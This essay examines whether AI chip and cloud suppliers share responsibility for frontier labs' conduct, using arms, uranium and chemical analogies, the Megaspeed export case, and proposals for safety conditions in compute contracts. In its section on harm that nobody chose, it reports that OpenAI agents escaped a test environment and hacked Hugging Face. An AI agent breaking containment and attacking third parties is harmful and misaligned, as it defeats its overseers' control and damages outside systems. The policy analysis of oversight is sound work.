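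- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, whom the statement calls its chief executive.
- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The statement announces no charges and refers only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred". It also does not accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026).

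On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related companies to its Entity List, so American companies need a licence to supply them and will probably not get one. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the reason, a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. This does not amount to a finding that diversion took place. One of the seven companies belongs to Alibaba, which says its subsidiary never diverted restricted chips.

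The more serious claims come from journalists and politicians. According to a Reuters article by Cherney, the New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had sent Nvidia chips to Malaysia and Indonesia, where they appeared to serve customers in China remotely. Senator Cotton (2025) described this as diversion through shell companies and asked for an investigation. Liang (2026) reports in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* that Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance with export law. Singapore's police are also investigating possible breaches of local law.

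Even if the newspaper was right, the remote service may have been legal, because the rule on rented chips did not yet exist. But selling the chips to Megaspeed would have required a licence if its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, so the case may depend more on who owned Megaspeed than on where it kept its servers. C4ADS says Megaspeed's owners "may have ties" to China. The company began as 7Road International, which Bloomberg describes as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business, and it changed owners twice in 2023.

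Liang reports Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. An Nvidia lawyer said that the company's checks had raised no "red flags", even though Megaspeed had no revenue and its ownership was unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026). A young company with no income, obscure owners and billions of dollars to spend ought to prompt questions about whose money it is, even though a new data-centre business may well have no revenue before its first servers arrive. If Nvidia did not ask those questions, it was careless, whether or not Megaspeed broke the law.

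Stopping direct sales may also not have been enough. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's finding that imports continued after Nvidia said it had cut Megaspeed off. Some of those chips may have come from earlier orders or from other sellers. If server makers or distributors were still supplying Megaspeed, Nvidia should have told them to stop, because by then it could identify a specific problem company, which Mexico could not do in its lawsuit against gun makers.

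American officials are also examining the close ties between Alice Huang and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive for most of this period. Those ties do not show that anyone relaxed the checks, but they are a good reason for a company to have someone outside the sales hierarchy approve its largest customers and to keep executives out of decisions about people they know well.

### A contract with no middleman

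A cloud provider that signs a contract with a frontier lab knows the lab's name, its purpose and roughly how much compute it will use. Since there is no careless dealer between them, better supervision of resellers would not reduce the danger when the customer is a domestic lab.

If Nvidia sells chips to a cloud company that rents them to a lab, the cloud company is in the gun shop's position, and Nvidia can reasonably ask how it checks its customers. But the comparison is useful only if some cloud companies are much less careful than others. When the lab is famous and every provider wants its business, there is no small group of careless providers to cut off.

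Negligent entrustment, an older doctrine that the immunity statute also exempts, fits a direct contract better. It occurs when a seller supplies a gun to someone the seller knows, or should know, is likely to use it in an unreasonably dangerous way, and that person does so and injures somebody. In 2012 a Missouri woman, Janet Delana, called a gun shop and begged it not to sell her mentally ill daughter another gun. Two days later the shop sold her daughter one, and within hours the daughter had killed her father with it. The state's supreme court allowed Delana to sue, and the defendants settled for $2.2 million.

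Two features of this doctrine suit frontier AI. First, the dangerous use has to be likely, but the injury doesn't. Someone who lends a car to a drunk driver is careless even though most drunk drivers get home without killing anyone, so a supplier could be careless in supporting a reckless training run that will probably end safely. Second, a supplier can be negligent even if the customer is not to blame, whereas complicity requires a wrong for the supplier to contribute to. Delana's daughter was severely ill, and a court later found her not guilty by reason of insanity, but the shop could still have been negligent.

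Frontier labs probably know more about training large models safely than anyone else, which is a good objection to refusing them as unfit if the worry is lack of skill. The objection is weaker if a lab is known to be taking risks, just as skill is a weaker reason to lend a racing driver a car if he has said he will practise on a public road and has not tested the brakes. The supplier would need evidence of such risks in a particular training run, and a general fear of AI would be no more sufficient than Mexico's general complaint about dealers.

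*Taamneh* would protect a cloud provider that rents small amounts of compute to anyone with a credit card, since it treats a dangerous customer like any other. A provider that assigns engineers to a lab, builds it a data centre and perhaps owns some of its shares does not treat that lab like any other customer. This doesn't make the provider an accomplice, because the lab may be doing nothing wrong. But the provider has only a few very large customers, so it can look carefully at each of them.

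## Making compute conditional on safety practices

A cloud provider could write safety requirements into its contracts and refuse to supply labs that reject them, without waiting for evidence that a lab is reckless. Since 2023 several researchers have proposed versions of this, though most wanted governments to set the requirements and suppliers to check them.

### From checking customers to setting conditions

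Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, modeled their scheme on the law that requires banks to establish who their customers are. The US government would set a threshold in total computing operations, and cloud providers would check every customer that approached it. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the compute used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million, so that the rules would affect only a handful of companies. The provider would identify the customer's directors and owners, ask what the compute was for, and report high-risk customers to the government.

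A provider could count each customer's compute from its billing records, without reading anybody's code. If the threshold were 10²⁶ operations, it might send warnings at 50% and 80%, and cut off a customer that reached 10²⁶ without completing the checks. But billing records also include experiments and trial runs, which Egan and Heim say can bring the total to two to four times the compute used in the final run. A lab could therefore cross the threshold while training a model whose final run needed only 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

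Most of these checks concern the customer's identity rather than its conduct. But Egan and Heim added that if the government made AI companies' voluntary safety promises compulsory, providers could also confirm that a lab followed safe-development practices before giving it access.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, developed the idea by describing four jobs for cloud providers:

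- As securers, they protect a lab's models and data from theft.
- As record-keepers, they store information about who used how much compute, so that investigators can trace an incident afterwards.
- As verifiers, they check whether a customer is doing what it declared, for example training several small models and not one large one.
- As enforcers, they restrict the compute of customers that break the rules.

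Cloud providers could help governments enforce safety rules on AI labs, much as airlines already keep passenger records, check identities and turn people away on governments' behalf. Heim and colleagues point out that a provider could also act without a law, by adding safety rules to its terms of service. If a lab broke them, the provider could stop one job, reduce the lab's capacity, fine it or close its account.

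Verification is the hardest of these jobs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers trying to hide their activity. A safety contract would also depend on test results, which a provider can't see without access to the lab's code or data.

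In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes applying the condition earlier, when a company acquires its chips. Governments would let a company accumulate large numbers of the newest chips only if it joined a regulatory scheme. Members would have to assess the risks of a frontier training run before starting it, protect their models from theft, report how they used their data centres and submit to independent tests. Belfield would eventually apply the same principle to countries, so that a state without a certified scheme of its own could not import the newest chips.

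This plan would apply to labs that own their chips, which a cloud contract can't do. But it would do little about the chips a lab already has, so its effect depends on how soon the lab needs new ones.

No government has adopted any of these schemes in full. The United States took a step towards them with a 2023 executive order that required developers to report very large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

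### What suppliers require now

Suppliers already set conditions on their services, mostly on how customers use them. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2025), forbids customers from using its AI services for intentional disinformation or to violate others' privacy rights. These rules suit a company that runs a chatbot on Amazon's tools better than a lab that rents chips to train its own model.

AWS's service terms contain a procedure that a safety contract could copy. If AWS reasonably believes that a customer's content breaks the law or an important term of the agreement, it notifies the customer. If the customer hasn't removed the content within two business days, AWS may disable it or suspend the service.

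The boldest condition so far came from Elon Musk. In May 2026 SpaceX, which had bought Musk's AI lab, xAI, agreed to supply Anthropic with all the capacity of its Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips (Axios, *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, 2026). Musk then wrote on X that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) noted that the press release didn't mention this condition, and Euronews (2026) could not confirm that it was in the contract.

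Even if it is, it would be a poor safety condition. It includes no test for what counts as harming humanity, and SpaceX could invoke it only after the harm had begun. The programmer Simon Willison assumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm, and in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026) he called this "a new form of supply chain risk for Anthropic".

SpaceX may not need the condition. Musk later described the deal as a 180-day lease that can then be cancelled with 90 days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. After the first six months, SpaceX could therefore take the chips back, whether because Anthropic had become dangerous or because xAI wanted them.

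### A contract in five parts

A better contract would specify in advance what the lab has to do (the condition), how the supplier will check that it has done so (the evidence), what counts as a breach (the trigger), how long the lab has to fix the breach (the cure period) and what happens if it doesn't (the sanction). The table below shows how this might work for a lab renting 32,000 chips for a 90-day training run. The time limits are illustrative.

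| Condition | Evidence | Trigger | Cure period | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An independent assessor has access to the run | The assessor's monthly confirmation | The assessor reports losing access | 7 days | No additional chips, then a pause |
| The lab tests for dangerous abilities at agreed points | The assessor's confirmation | The lab misses a test | 2 days | The run pauses until the lab does the test |
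| The lab stops if a result crosses a limit it set beforehand | The assessor's notice, and the supplier's own usage records | The limit is crossed and the chips are still training | None | Immediate pause, followed by a review |
| The lab reports serious incidents within 14 days | Incident reports, and later disclosures | An incident comes to light that the lab knew about and didn't report | 30 days to explain and fix the cause | No contract for the next run |

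The conditions all concern things the lab can do, such as running a test on the thirtieth day, because a lab can't promise that its model will never hurt anyone. The triggers are events, such as a missed test, so the supplier only has to learn that one occurred and doesn't have to decide whether the model is safe.

The cure period should depend on whether waiting makes the danger worse. A lab that files an incident report late can have a month to explain the delay. The third condition has no cure period because a run that has crossed its limit has to stop at once.

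The third condition also lets the lab set its own limit, which keeps the supplier from imposing its own theory of AI risk. But a careless lab could set a limit that no model would ever reach. The supplier could reduce this problem by asking the assessor, before the run starts, whether the limit could ever require stopping it.

A contract that covers only training would miss a growing part of the danger. Ansari (2026) explains in *Beyond Training* that a model can gain abilities after training if its developer lets it reason longer or try a problem many times. An ability that would take 10²⁶ operations of training might need only 10²⁴ if the lab uses more compute each time it runs the model. The conditions should therefore also apply when a lab rents large amounts of compute to run a model, including for internal use before any release.

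### Who could supply the evidence

In three of the four rows, the evidence comes mainly from an assessor, so the contract can work only as well as the assessor's access and independence allow.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profession of auditors who would use confidential information to check labs' safety claims, much as accountants check a company's finances. The auditors would examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, its security and how its managers make safety decisions. They would look for four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction.

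Brundage and colleagues also define four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception. They recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, for frontier labs in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced labs. The top two are not yet feasible. A supplier signing a contract today could therefore get an informed outsider's judgment on whether a lab had kept its promises, but couldn't demand proof that the lab was hiding nothing.

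An audit can also go out of date within days, because labs change their models constantly. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. A short monthly confirmation during the run would be much more useful to a supplier than a certificate issued before it.

Labs have begun to give outside evaluators the necessary access. Anthropic's "An update on independent evaluators" announced in October 2026 that the company had given six people from the evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in "Our first phase of embedded assessments". These assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay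 publication.

These arrangements weaken the objection that no lab would let outsiders see its work. But they were designed to inform the public, and a supplier needs to know sooner. A two-month delay may do little harm to a public report, but most of a 90-day run would be over by then. The contract should let the assessor tell the supplier as soon as a trigger occurs.

Brundage and colleagues recommend keeping auditors independent of the labs through disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between lab and auditor, and standard terms so that a lab can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Letting the supplier choose and pay the auditor would help only if the supplier had no stake in the lab.

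### How much leverage suppliers have

A supplier's condition has little force if customers can buy elsewhere, as happened with Smith & Wesson. In March 2000 the gunmaker settled with the Clinton administration and several cities that had sued or threatened to sue the industry. It promised safer designs and said it would supply only dealers who accepted a code of conduct that included limits on bulk sales. Gun owners and some dealers boycotted the company, and its sales fell sharply. The other large manufacturers didn't join the agreement. Tomkins, the British group that had bought Smith & Wesson for more than $110 million in 1987, sold it for $15 million in 2001. The Bush administration didn't enforce the agreement, which soon lapsed in practice.

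A cloud provider starts from a stronger position than Smith & Wesson did. A frontier lab can't replace tens of thousands of connected chips as easily as a gun buyer could choose another company's pistol, especially in a shortage. But Smith & Wesson also suffered because its most committed customers saw the conditions as a betrayal. Some labs might see a safety condition the same way and hold it against the provider when chips are plentiful.

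Leverage is also useless to a supplier that won't risk losing the sale. France's arms sales did little to moderate Egypt or Saudi Arabia, although both countries' armed forces use complex equipment that needs French support. A contract can make the threat of a cut-off more credible, because the supplier commits to the sanction in advance instead of having to decide during a dispute.

A cloud provider has the most leverage during a training run, when moving to another provider would cost the lab time. It has much less when the lab is choosing where to train its next model. Suppose the lab expects safety conditions to delay a 90-day run by a week. It has to rent the chips for the extra week, which adds

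7 ÷ 90 ≈ 8%

to its bill. A competitor without conditions could charge 7% more and still be cheaper. The lab may also care far more about losing a week to its rivals than about the rent, in which case it would pay a much higher premium.

If one supplier doesn't require safety practices, a lab can avoid every other supplier's conditions by going there, as long as that supplier has enough spare chips for one training run. In a shortage it may not, and the lab may have to accept another supplier's conditions or wait. Suppliers who want to introduce conditions would therefore do better to start while chips are scarce.

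### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A customer with enough power can also punish a supplier for its conditions, as happened to Anthropic when it sold AI models to the US military. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security work but still prohibited the use of its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Dario Amodei three days to accept such a term, but Anthropic refused.

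President Trump and Hegseth ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products permanently. They also declared the company a supply chain risk and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the government's record justifying these actions as "slim".

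The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the results conflict. In August Judge Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, held one designation unlawful. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Lin wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" and pointed out that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a risk. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

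The appeal court's decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The Pentagon's best argument is that an elected government, not a software company, should decide which lawful operations the military carries out. A commander also can't depend on a tool that its maker might disable. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the government could decline to buy the product, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The company says the government shut it out for disagreeing with the administration.

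The Pentagon's argument justifies buying a different model, and probably keeping Claude out of contractors' military work too. But it doesn't justify banning contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic, because such a ban protects no military system and looks much more like punishment.

A compute supplier that put conditions on a private lab would not normally provoke the government in this way. But if the lab did military work, a pause might interrupt that work, and officials could then treat the supplier's power to pause as a security risk. A supplier could reduce this danger by limiting the sanction to new training runs, so that the services the military already uses would continue. That might not satisfy a government that wants the next model as soon as possible.

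### Rivals, investors and antitrust law

Private conditions would give SpaceX and Google, which both run frontier labs, power over a competitor that rents from them. A supplier that competes with its customer gains if the customer's run stops. A supplier that has invested in the customer has the opposite problem, because a pause could reduce the value of its shares. An independent assessor helps with both problems, because neither supplier would decide whether a trigger had occurred.

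The supplier should also accept the same conditions for its own lab. Google doesn't rent its chips from anybody, so a system based only on contracts would constrain Anthropic but not Google. Heim and colleagues would apply the rules to a company's internal use of compute too, but that requires a law. Without one, the supplier could publish its conditions and give an assessor the same access to its own training runs as to its customers'. A supplier that refused would struggle to persuade anyone that its conditions were about safety.

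Suppliers can't easily prevent defection by acting together, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors not to deal with a customer. A safety motive may not protect them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was lawful because it protected public safety.

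Egan and Heim warn that antitrust law may make it risky for providers even to share records to catch a lab that splits its work between them, but note that US regulators have accepted companies sharing information about cyberattacks. Providers could also use cryptographic methods that reveal only the customers they have in common. A joint refusal to supply is harder to defend than either. But each supplier could independently decide to require an audit to the same public standard, which would produce much the same result without an agreement.

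Suppliers would also have to respect their customers' privacy. Goemans, Altman and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, think that cloud providers might detect misuse by looking for suspicious content and unusual bursts of activity, but they also list serious obstacles, including privacy law, confidentiality agreements and cost (*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, 2026). These obstacles are greatest when a provider monitors thousands of users. A contract with one large lab can avoid many of them, because the lab agrees to give an assessor access and the provider sees only the results.

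### Voluntary terms and a legal mandate

A law could solve several of these problems. If every supplier had to demand the same audit, a lab couldn't avoid it by changing providers, and suppliers wouldn't need an agreement among themselves. The law could also cover labs that own their chips. It would leave the hardest decision, how much danger is acceptable, to elected officials.

The law would also have to be enforced, as the history of bank reporting shows. From 1972, American banks had to report large cash transactions, but Egan and Heim recount that regulators didn't enforce the rule for more than a decade and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. Some customers then began splitting their cash into amounts under the $10,000 reporting limit, much as a lab might split a training run between providers to stay under a compute threshold.

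A mandate also raises a constitutional problem that a contract mostly avoids. Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring* that First and Fourth Amendment liberties are at stake if the US government forces providers to give it access to customers' encrypted data. A law that required only an assessor's certificate would be less intrusive than one that required suppliers to inspect the work themselves.

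A supplier can introduce voluntary terms at the next contract renewal, and those terms can outlast a change of government, unlike the 2023 executive order. But they are weakest against the labs that most need them, since a lab that objects to any outside check has the strongest reason to look for a supplier that doesn't require one. A supplier acting alone can still refuse to help such a lab, and in a shortage it can give the chips to a lab that accepts the conditions. But it can't stop the first lab from training elsewhere unless other suppliers also refuse or a legislature requires them to.

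## Where AI compute differs from weapons

Safety conditions treat compute as something a supplier should sell with care, much as an exporter should sell bombs. Some of the differences between accelerators and bombs reduce a compute supplier's responsibility, while others increase it or change what the supplier has to do.

### Huang's reply and the large cluster

Unlike weapons, accelerators have many uses that threaten nobody, such as gaming. Jensen Huang made this point at Stanford when he rejected the comparison between GPUs and atomic bombs. According to Tom's Hardware, he said a billion people have Nvidia GPUs and he recommends them to his family, "but I don't advocate atomic bombs to anybody".

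Christensen's presumption against arming oppressive regimes doesn't apply to chips in general, so anyone who objects to an ordinary chip sale has to give a reason. Because of this difference, a compute supplier has very little responsibility for what most of its customers do.

But the billion people Huang cites are presumably mostly gamers, while Nvidia now earns most of its money from data centres rather than consumers.

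If a lab orders a cluster of 100,000 chips and each needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, the cluster needs 200 megawatts. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing*, Huang estimates that a one-gigawatt "AI factory" costs $50–60 billion, so this cluster would cost about $10–12 billion. A buyer spending that much will have a plan for the chips, and a supplier that helps design the system will know roughly what it is. In a comment on the Tom's Hardware article, one reader suggested that a GPU is like 0.001% of an atomic bomb factory, which would make this cluster equivalent to one whole factory.

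A product can be harmless in small amounts and still deserve questions in large ones. A pharmacist might recommend one packet of paracetamol but would want to know why somebody needed 100,000. That buyer could have an innocent reason, and so could an AI lab buying a large computing cluster. The lab could use the cluster to train a model that designs medicines, but it could also switch the same machines to a different project the next day.

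Patel told Huang that AI is not a nuclear weapon "but it enables a weapon of a kind". Huang replied that one might as well say the same of memory chips or electricity. Patel pointed out that the United States does restrict the technology for making the most advanced memory. Electricity supports Huang's argument better, because a lab can't train a model without it and hardly anyone would blame the power company for what the model did. But a power company generally has to serve everyone in its area, and its product has no special connection with AI. A company that designs chips for training large models and helps to connect 100,000 of them makes a much more specific contribution, and it can't dismiss questions about that cluster by pointing out that it also sells chips to gamers.

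### Harm that nobody chose

When a bomb kills civilians, somebody usually decided to drop it, even if they were aiming at something else. If a lab lost control of a model, perhaps no one would have chosen any part of the harm.

OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for hosting AI models, according to *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026). When the journalist Ezra Klein asked Jensen Huang about the incident in September 2026, Huang said, "Don't ship the product" if it isn't ready. He called the labs "companies with agency" that can hold back anything they believe is unsafe, according to *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (TechSpot, 2026). If they really had no way to contain their experiments, he said, "we have to shut the labs down", because the damage to humanity would be too great.

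Huang is right that the main duty belongs to the lab, which runs the experiment and can stop it. But holding back the product would not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents escaped during testing. His second principle, that labs should close if they can't contain their experiments, is also hard to reconcile with selling chips to a lab that admits it can't contain them. Any supplier can decline such a lab's next order, even though only a government can shut the lab down.

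Huang could reply that no lab has admitted this. Dina reports that more than 1,300 lab employees signed a letter saying that competition is too intense for any company to slow down alone, but that claim concerns speed rather than containment, and Huang rejected it. He did support the letter's call for outside safety auditors. He also said that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification, while most labs put 80% into making their models more capable. He expects the labs to reverse that split and thinks their evaluation compute could grow tenfold, which would also be good for Nvidia's sales.

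A supplier is less to blame for supplying a careless customer than a murderous one. Precautions are also more useful when the customer has no wish to harm, because a lab that fears an accident has good reason to accept outside checks, while a torturer has no interest in advice on how to avoid hurting people. In the domestic-lab case, a supplier should therefore usually begin by asking the lab for better precautions, and refuse to supply it only if it won't take them.

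If a terrorist uses an AI lab's model to design a pathogen, the company that supplied the lab's chips is about as far removed from the harm as a gunmaker's steel supplier is from a shooting. The lab can screen its users, but the chip company probably doesn't know who they are.

### When the seller is also in danger

The victims of exported weapons usually live far from the factory. BAE's employees in Lancashire were in no danger from the jets they built for Saudi Arabia. But an AI system that nobody controlled could hurt anyone, including the people who sold the chips. Software from one of Nvidia's customers attacked Hugging Face, which, as TechSpot notes, Nvidia now owns.

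One might expect this to make suppliers careful for their own sake. But a supplier bears only a tiny part of the danger. The invented compute contract discussed earlier gave each person on Earth about a one in 8 million chance of dying. If the supplier has 40,000 employees, the expected number of deaths among them is

40,000 ÷ 8,000,000 = 0.005,

compared with 1,000 worldwide. The profit from the contract could easily seem more important. Fear also restrains only people who believe in the danger, and Huang told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 is zero, according to Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*.

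Governments usually excuse arming bad regimes by citing their duty to protect their own citizens. When a sale of AI compute puts those citizens at risk too, that duty also becomes a reason against the sale, so the supplier needs a stronger justification. The danger also gives the supplier's government a reason to act that it lacks when the victims are foreigners who can't vote.

It also gives Americans a reason to care how safely Chinese labs work, not only whether those labs help the Chinese military. Huang appears to agree. *黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the Klein interview, reports his view that the two countries should cooperate on AI safety because unsafe AI in either would harm everybody.

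### Harm without a record

An army often has a record of abuses, while the worst AI harms have no precedent. Huang relies heavily on this lack of precedent. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'* (Ruberry, 2026) quotes him as saying that existential fears are "not grounded on science". When Klein mentioned that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, puts the chance of societal destruction at 10%, Huang called the estimate irresponsible. He recalled that Hinton had once advised people to stop training radiologists, which turned out to be bad advice.

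Hinton's mistaken forecast about radiologists is a fair reason to distrust his other forecasts, but not to conclude that the chance of AI ending the world is zero. Huang's figure of zero has no better scientific basis than 10%. Dina also points out that only weeks before giving that figure, Huang had said labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two remarks are compatible, since a lab could do a great deal of damage without ending the world, but a supplier needs to worry about such damage too.

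Huang made a better point in June, when he said that a government should be "very specific about the risk" before it imposes export controls (Fortune (2026)). A supplier should also be specific before it turns a customer away, and a general fear of AI is not enough. But a risk can be specific even if the harm has never occurred at full scale. For example, if a lab's agents have already escaped from a test environment and its next model will be better at hacking, that is a particular danger the lab could investigate and reduce.

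The lack of a record of past harm reduces a supplier's blame. A supplier that asked sensible questions before a disaster nobody had good reason to expect would deserve much less blame than an arms exporter that ignored ten years of UN reports. But the supplier still has to take precautions before any record accumulates, because the first harmful incident might be the worst.

There is better evidence in the adversary case on whether the chips contribute. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) reports that Chinese developers trained 100 of 103 models from 2024 on American hardware. According to Tom's Hardware, public documents showed that Chinese universities with close ties to China's military industry had acquired servers with Nvidia's A100 chips. Huang expects the Chinese military to avoid American AI technology, just as the Pentagon avoids China's.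 That is plausible for equipment on a warship, but a university laboratory has less reason to worry that a foreign government might interfere with its chips.

### Few sellers and few buyers

A lab that wants 100,000 of the best accelerators has only a handful of possible suppliers, while a government that wants rifles can choose from dozens of manufacturers. The contrast is weaker for fighter jets, which few companies make. A supplier with few rivals can less plausibly claim that another company would have filled the order, and its refusal is more likely to change what the lab can do.

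A supplier with a few large customers can also afford to examine each one closely. If a thorough review of a lab cost $1 million, it would add 0.01% to the price of a $10 billion cluster. A gunmaker could not spend anywhere near that much on each person who buys a pistol.

But a supplier that gets much of its income from five labs risks a large loss if it offends one of them, and it may also be an investor in its customers. Huang told Patel that if American labs don't have enough money for Nvidia's chips, "we even invest in them". An arms maker such as BAE can't buy shares in the air forces it supplies. A supplier with a stake in its customer has more to lose by refusing a sale, but it can also ask for more information than a supplier without one.

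A concentrated market therefore increases both the supplier's responsibility to look carefully before it sells and the harm from a mistaken refusal. A gun shop that loses one manufacturer can stock another brand, but a lab that loses one of its few suppliers might have to abandon a model, even a safe and useful one.

### From an object to a service

Compute also makes it less clear what counts as a sale. According to the Geneva Academy, participants at its 2025 seminar said that military AI replaces "the transfer of a discrete object" with a continuous service that turns data into targets. They mentioned Lavender and The Gospel, Israeli systems that process surveillance data and recommend people to attack. They thought this shift to a service complicated the legal ideas of supply and complicity. Investors now struggle even to define a weapons company when a software firm such as Palantir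 is central to military operations.

A company that runs a targeting service, like one that maintains fighter jets, contributes to its customer's operations every day, so anything it learns about those operations affects its responsibility for continuing the work. Unlike maintenance, though, a targeting service also suggests whom to bomb.

Rented compute is a continuing service that the provider can withdraw, though the provider does not pick targets or design a lab's models. AI Frontiers argues that the United States should rent chips to foreign customers instead of selling them, because renting preserves more control.

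A supplier that rents out chips therefore has more continuing responsibility than one that sells them. This creates a perverse incentive to sell chips outright and so avoid learning how they are used. A supplier that sells for that reason does not escape responsibility. A supplier with an honest reason to sell, such as a customer lab that wants its own data centre, should do more of its checking before delivery.

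### What uranium suppliers have to consider

Patel proposed enriched uranium as a closer comparison than bombs, because it can do good or harm and "we still don't want to send enriched uranium to other countries". Huang called this a "lousy analogy". The analogy is better than either of them suggested, because countries do sell each other enriched uranium. Reactor fuel is usually enriched to 3–5% uranium-235, far below the roughly 90% typical of weapons, and many nuclear power stations run on imported fuel.

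Suppliers attach conditions to these sales. The buyer promises to use the material peacefully, admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and may not pass it on without the supplier's consent. The main supplier countries began to coordinate such rules after 1974, when India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

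Uranium is a closer analogy for AI compute than weapons are in one respect, because it is a useful material that becomes much more dangerous above a certain purity and quantity. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Compute thresholds follow the same approach but work less well, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little from year to year, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a lab needs for a given ability. Inspectors can also measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, but they can't tell from a chip which models it has trained.

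Nuclear law also covers accidents by lawful customers. Under the main international liability conventions, only the operator of a power station generally has to compensate victims, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. Victims know whom to sue, the operator has to carry insurance, and companies remain willing to supply parts. This is the best support for Huang's view that responsibility belongs with the labs. But the arrangement depends on a regulator that inspects each power station and can close it, and frontier training has no equivalent. Without one, sparing suppliers from responsibility would just remove a reason for them to check their customers.

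### What chemical suppliers have to consider

Ammonium nitrate is a fertiliser that terrorists also use to make bombs. Sellers in the European Union must report suspicious purchases of such chemicals within 24 hours. Like the checks on arms buyers and chip resellers, these rules are meant to catch customers who hide their purpose.

The chemical can also explode without anyone intending it. In August 2020, about 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate exploded in the port of Beirut, killing more than 200 people, after officials had left it in a warehouse for years.

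Some manufacturers of ethylene oxide, a toxic and highly flammable gas used to make antifreeze and sterilise medical equipment, inspect a customer's tanks and unloading equipment before the first delivery. If the tanks aren't safe, the customer has to fix them before it gets any gas. The inspection is meant to catch carelessness, so an honest customer can still fail it. Arms exporters sometimes check that a buyer's armoury is secure, but mainly to stop theft and diversion.

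Chemical companies' practice of checking a customer's storage before delivery is the closest model for selling compute to a domestic lab, but it has one serious weakness. An ethylene oxide manufacturer knows more about the gas than most of its customers, so it can tell them how to store it. A chip company knows less about a new model than the lab training it, and even the lab may not know what the model will be able to do. The chip company can still check the lab before delivery, but it needs someone else to tell it which safeguards to check for.
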